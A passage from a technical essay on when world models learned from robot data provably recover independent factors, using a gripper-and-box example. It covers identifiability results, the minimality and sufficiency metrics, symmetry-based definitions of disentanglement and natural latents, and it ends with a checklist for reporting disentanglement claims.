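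They proved that the minimum count recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and their effects never cancel out. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, the lighting may affect every pixel while the box affects only a few. Brightness and contrast would fail the condition because both affect the whole image. In tests where two variables had identical sets, DSReg found the plane that the pair spans but not the individual variables. When the sets differed, it recovered the variables almost fully. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

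### Why the data policy matters

These guarantees also depend on how the robot behaved while collecting data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* tests this with a simulated two-joint arm. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian, the true angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variation in the learned code. On recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the angles never explained more than 50%. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the result does not show which one mattered most.

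A model can recover the state without learning what actions do. If the state always determines the action, as when the gripper copied the signal light, a model using only the log can't separate the action's effect from the state's.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear Gaussian dynamics, a LeJEPA-style model recovers both the state and the effect of actions, up to one common rotation. The actions must vary in every direction even when the state is fixed, and the state's linear features must be predictable enough to stand out from nonlinear ones. In principle, any amount of random variation in the actions is enough, but a small amount still allows large errors. If the variation has standard deviation σ, a model's error on widely varied actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the logged ones. With σ = 0.1, a model with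 an error of 0.01 on the logged actions can have an error of 1 on widely varied ones. In the paper's simulations, models trained with too little variation predicted the logged behaviour well but produced poor plans.

### When the real factors are dependent

A correct representation can also fail an independence test. When the free gripper hovers on the box's side 80% of the time, with left and right equally likely, A and E share 0.28 bits. A and D are independent, because the gripper is on the box's side equally often on the left and on the right. A method that selects for independent parts would therefore favor A and D, the wrong pair. Hausdorff Factorized Support accepts both pairs because it requires only that all combinations be possible.

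*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* proposes two measures that remain valid when factors are dependent. Minimality is the share of a latent variable's information that concerns its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the latent variable captures:

minimality = I(latent; factor) / I(latent; image)

sufficiency = I(latent; factor) / I(factor; image)

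To score a whole representation, we match each latent variable with its best factor and average the minimalities, then match each factor with its best latent variable and average the sufficiencies. For the hovering gripper, this gives:

| Stored pair | Bits the parts share | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| E, E | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

The correct pair gets full marks on both. The last row stores the box twice and omits the gripper, which minimality alone would miss.

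If a latent variable is perfectly minimal, then once its true factor is known, the variable gives no more information about the other factors or about irrelevant details such as shadows. This is a conditional independence in which the factor plays the role of the shared part. If the latent variable is perfectly sufficient, then once its value is known, the rest of the representation and the image give no more information about the factor.

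In a test with four artificial factors, only these two measures gave a perfect representation the maximum score at every level of dependence between the factors. A second experiment trained 36 encoders on each of three sets of images and introduced correlations between the factors. Sufficiency still tracked how accurately a small classifier could predict a factor from one latent variable, while other scores lost much of their correlation with that accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for sufficiency, which measures nearly the same thing as the classifier's accuracy. Minimality tracked a separate score of whether changing one factor changes only its own latent variable, while most other measures tracked that score weakly or not at all.

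Both measures require knowing the true factors, so they can be used to evaluate a representation but not to find one. They are also poor at detecting a wrong representation when two factors almost always agree. If the gripper were on the box's side 99% of the time, a representation that stored the box twice would have a minimality of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.96.

### Defining factors by what can change them

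Another approach is based on which changes are possible, regardless of how often combinations occur. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Higgins and colleagues start from a group of transformations, a set of reversible changes that can be carried out in succession. When the group is a product of smaller groups, a representation is disentangled if each smaller group changes one part of it and leaves the others alone. Changing the world and then encoding it must also give the same result as encoding it and then changing the code. In an example explained in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022), one smaller group changes an object's position and another changes its size.

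This definition can handle the hovering gripper, since someone can still move the gripper and the box separately. But the definition depends on how one divides the group. For the two bits, the possible changes are to flip A, flip E, flip both or do nothing. Any two of the three flips generate this group. Dividing it into "flip A" and "flip E" gives (A, E), "flip A" and "flip both" gives (D, E), and "flip E" and "flip both" gives (A, D), so the original ambiguity remains. Someone has to say which changes are basic, and for a robot the natural choice is its own actions. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner needs to see transitions, not just still observations.

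Robot actions often don't form a group, because a group contains only reversible changes. The command "go left" brings the gripper to the left from either side, so no single later command can always return it to where it was. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, extend the definition to such cases. They treat two sequences of actions as the same if both have the same result from every state, then tabulate what happens when one follows another. In a two-by-two grid whose edges wrap around, for example, moving up and moving down have the same effect, and doing either twice returns to the starting cell.

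If the table forms a group, Dean and colleagues' framework reproduces the earlier definition. If it doesn't, they use category theory to generalize both requirements and show that each part of a disentangled representation can have its own condition for matching the world. They develop the framework for fully observed worlds with discrete states and present it as a foundation for later applications, so it doesn't yet provide a test for a trained network.

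### When two modellers must agree

We can ask which factors every good model must contain, even if nobody can say which ones are real. Wentworth and Lorell study this question in *Natural Latents* (2025). In their setup, two modellers agree on the probabilities of two observations, O₁ and O₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable must make O₁ and O₂ independent once its value is fixed. This is the condition for a lossless split, with the latent variable as the shared part.

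Wentworth and Lorell proved that the first modeller's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when it is also redundant, meaning that O₁ and O₂ each determine it on their own. They call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let L be a natural latent and M any other variable that makes O₁ and O₂ independent. L can be computed from O₁ alone or from O₂ alone. Given M, the two results are independent but always equal, which is possible only if M determines L. Conversely, suppose L is a function of every latent variable the second modeller could use to make the observations independent. O₁ and O₂ are both such variables, so each observation must determine L.

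The grasp place meets both conditions if one sensor reports the contact and the gripper's side, and another reports the contact and the box's side. Either reading is enough to determine whether there is a grasp and where, and the two readings are independent given the grasp place. Any other shared part that makes this split lossless must therefore contain the grasp place.

If the sensors report only the two sides, neither reveals the grasp place. One modeller could then use the gripper's side as the shared part, and another could use the box's side. Both splits would be lossless, but neither modeller could compute the other's variable.

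Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions, which matter because exact redundancy is rare in noisy data. The guarantee covers only what the observations share, so it doesn't determine how to describe a free gripper's position. The modellers must also agree on what counts as O₁ and O₂, which is again a choice of columns.

### What a disentanglement claim should report

A claim that a world model has separated the gripper from the box needs at least four pieces of information beyond a disentanglement score:

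1. The shared part, and how large it is. "The two parts are independent given the grasp place" is a different claim from "the two parts are independent", and for a gripper that sometimes holds the box, only the first can be true of the real factors.
2. The information lost, in bits, given that shared part. A researcher should measure it for the current state and again for the next state given the current state and the action, since (D, E) passed the first test and failed the second. Rare events such as grasps need their own figure.
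3. The data policy. This includes how the robot chose its actions, how much they varied when the state was the same, and whether the log records them. A model trained on a robot that never saw the box move has no basis for preferring A to D.
4. The assumptions that fix the factors, and the ambiguity that remains. IFactor's assumptions fix four blocks but not their contents, LeJEPA's fix the state up to a rotation, and DSReg's fix each variable up to order and sign. If the evidence is a comparison with labelled factors instead, the claim should say who chose the labels, because D would also score perfectly against a list of factors that included it.
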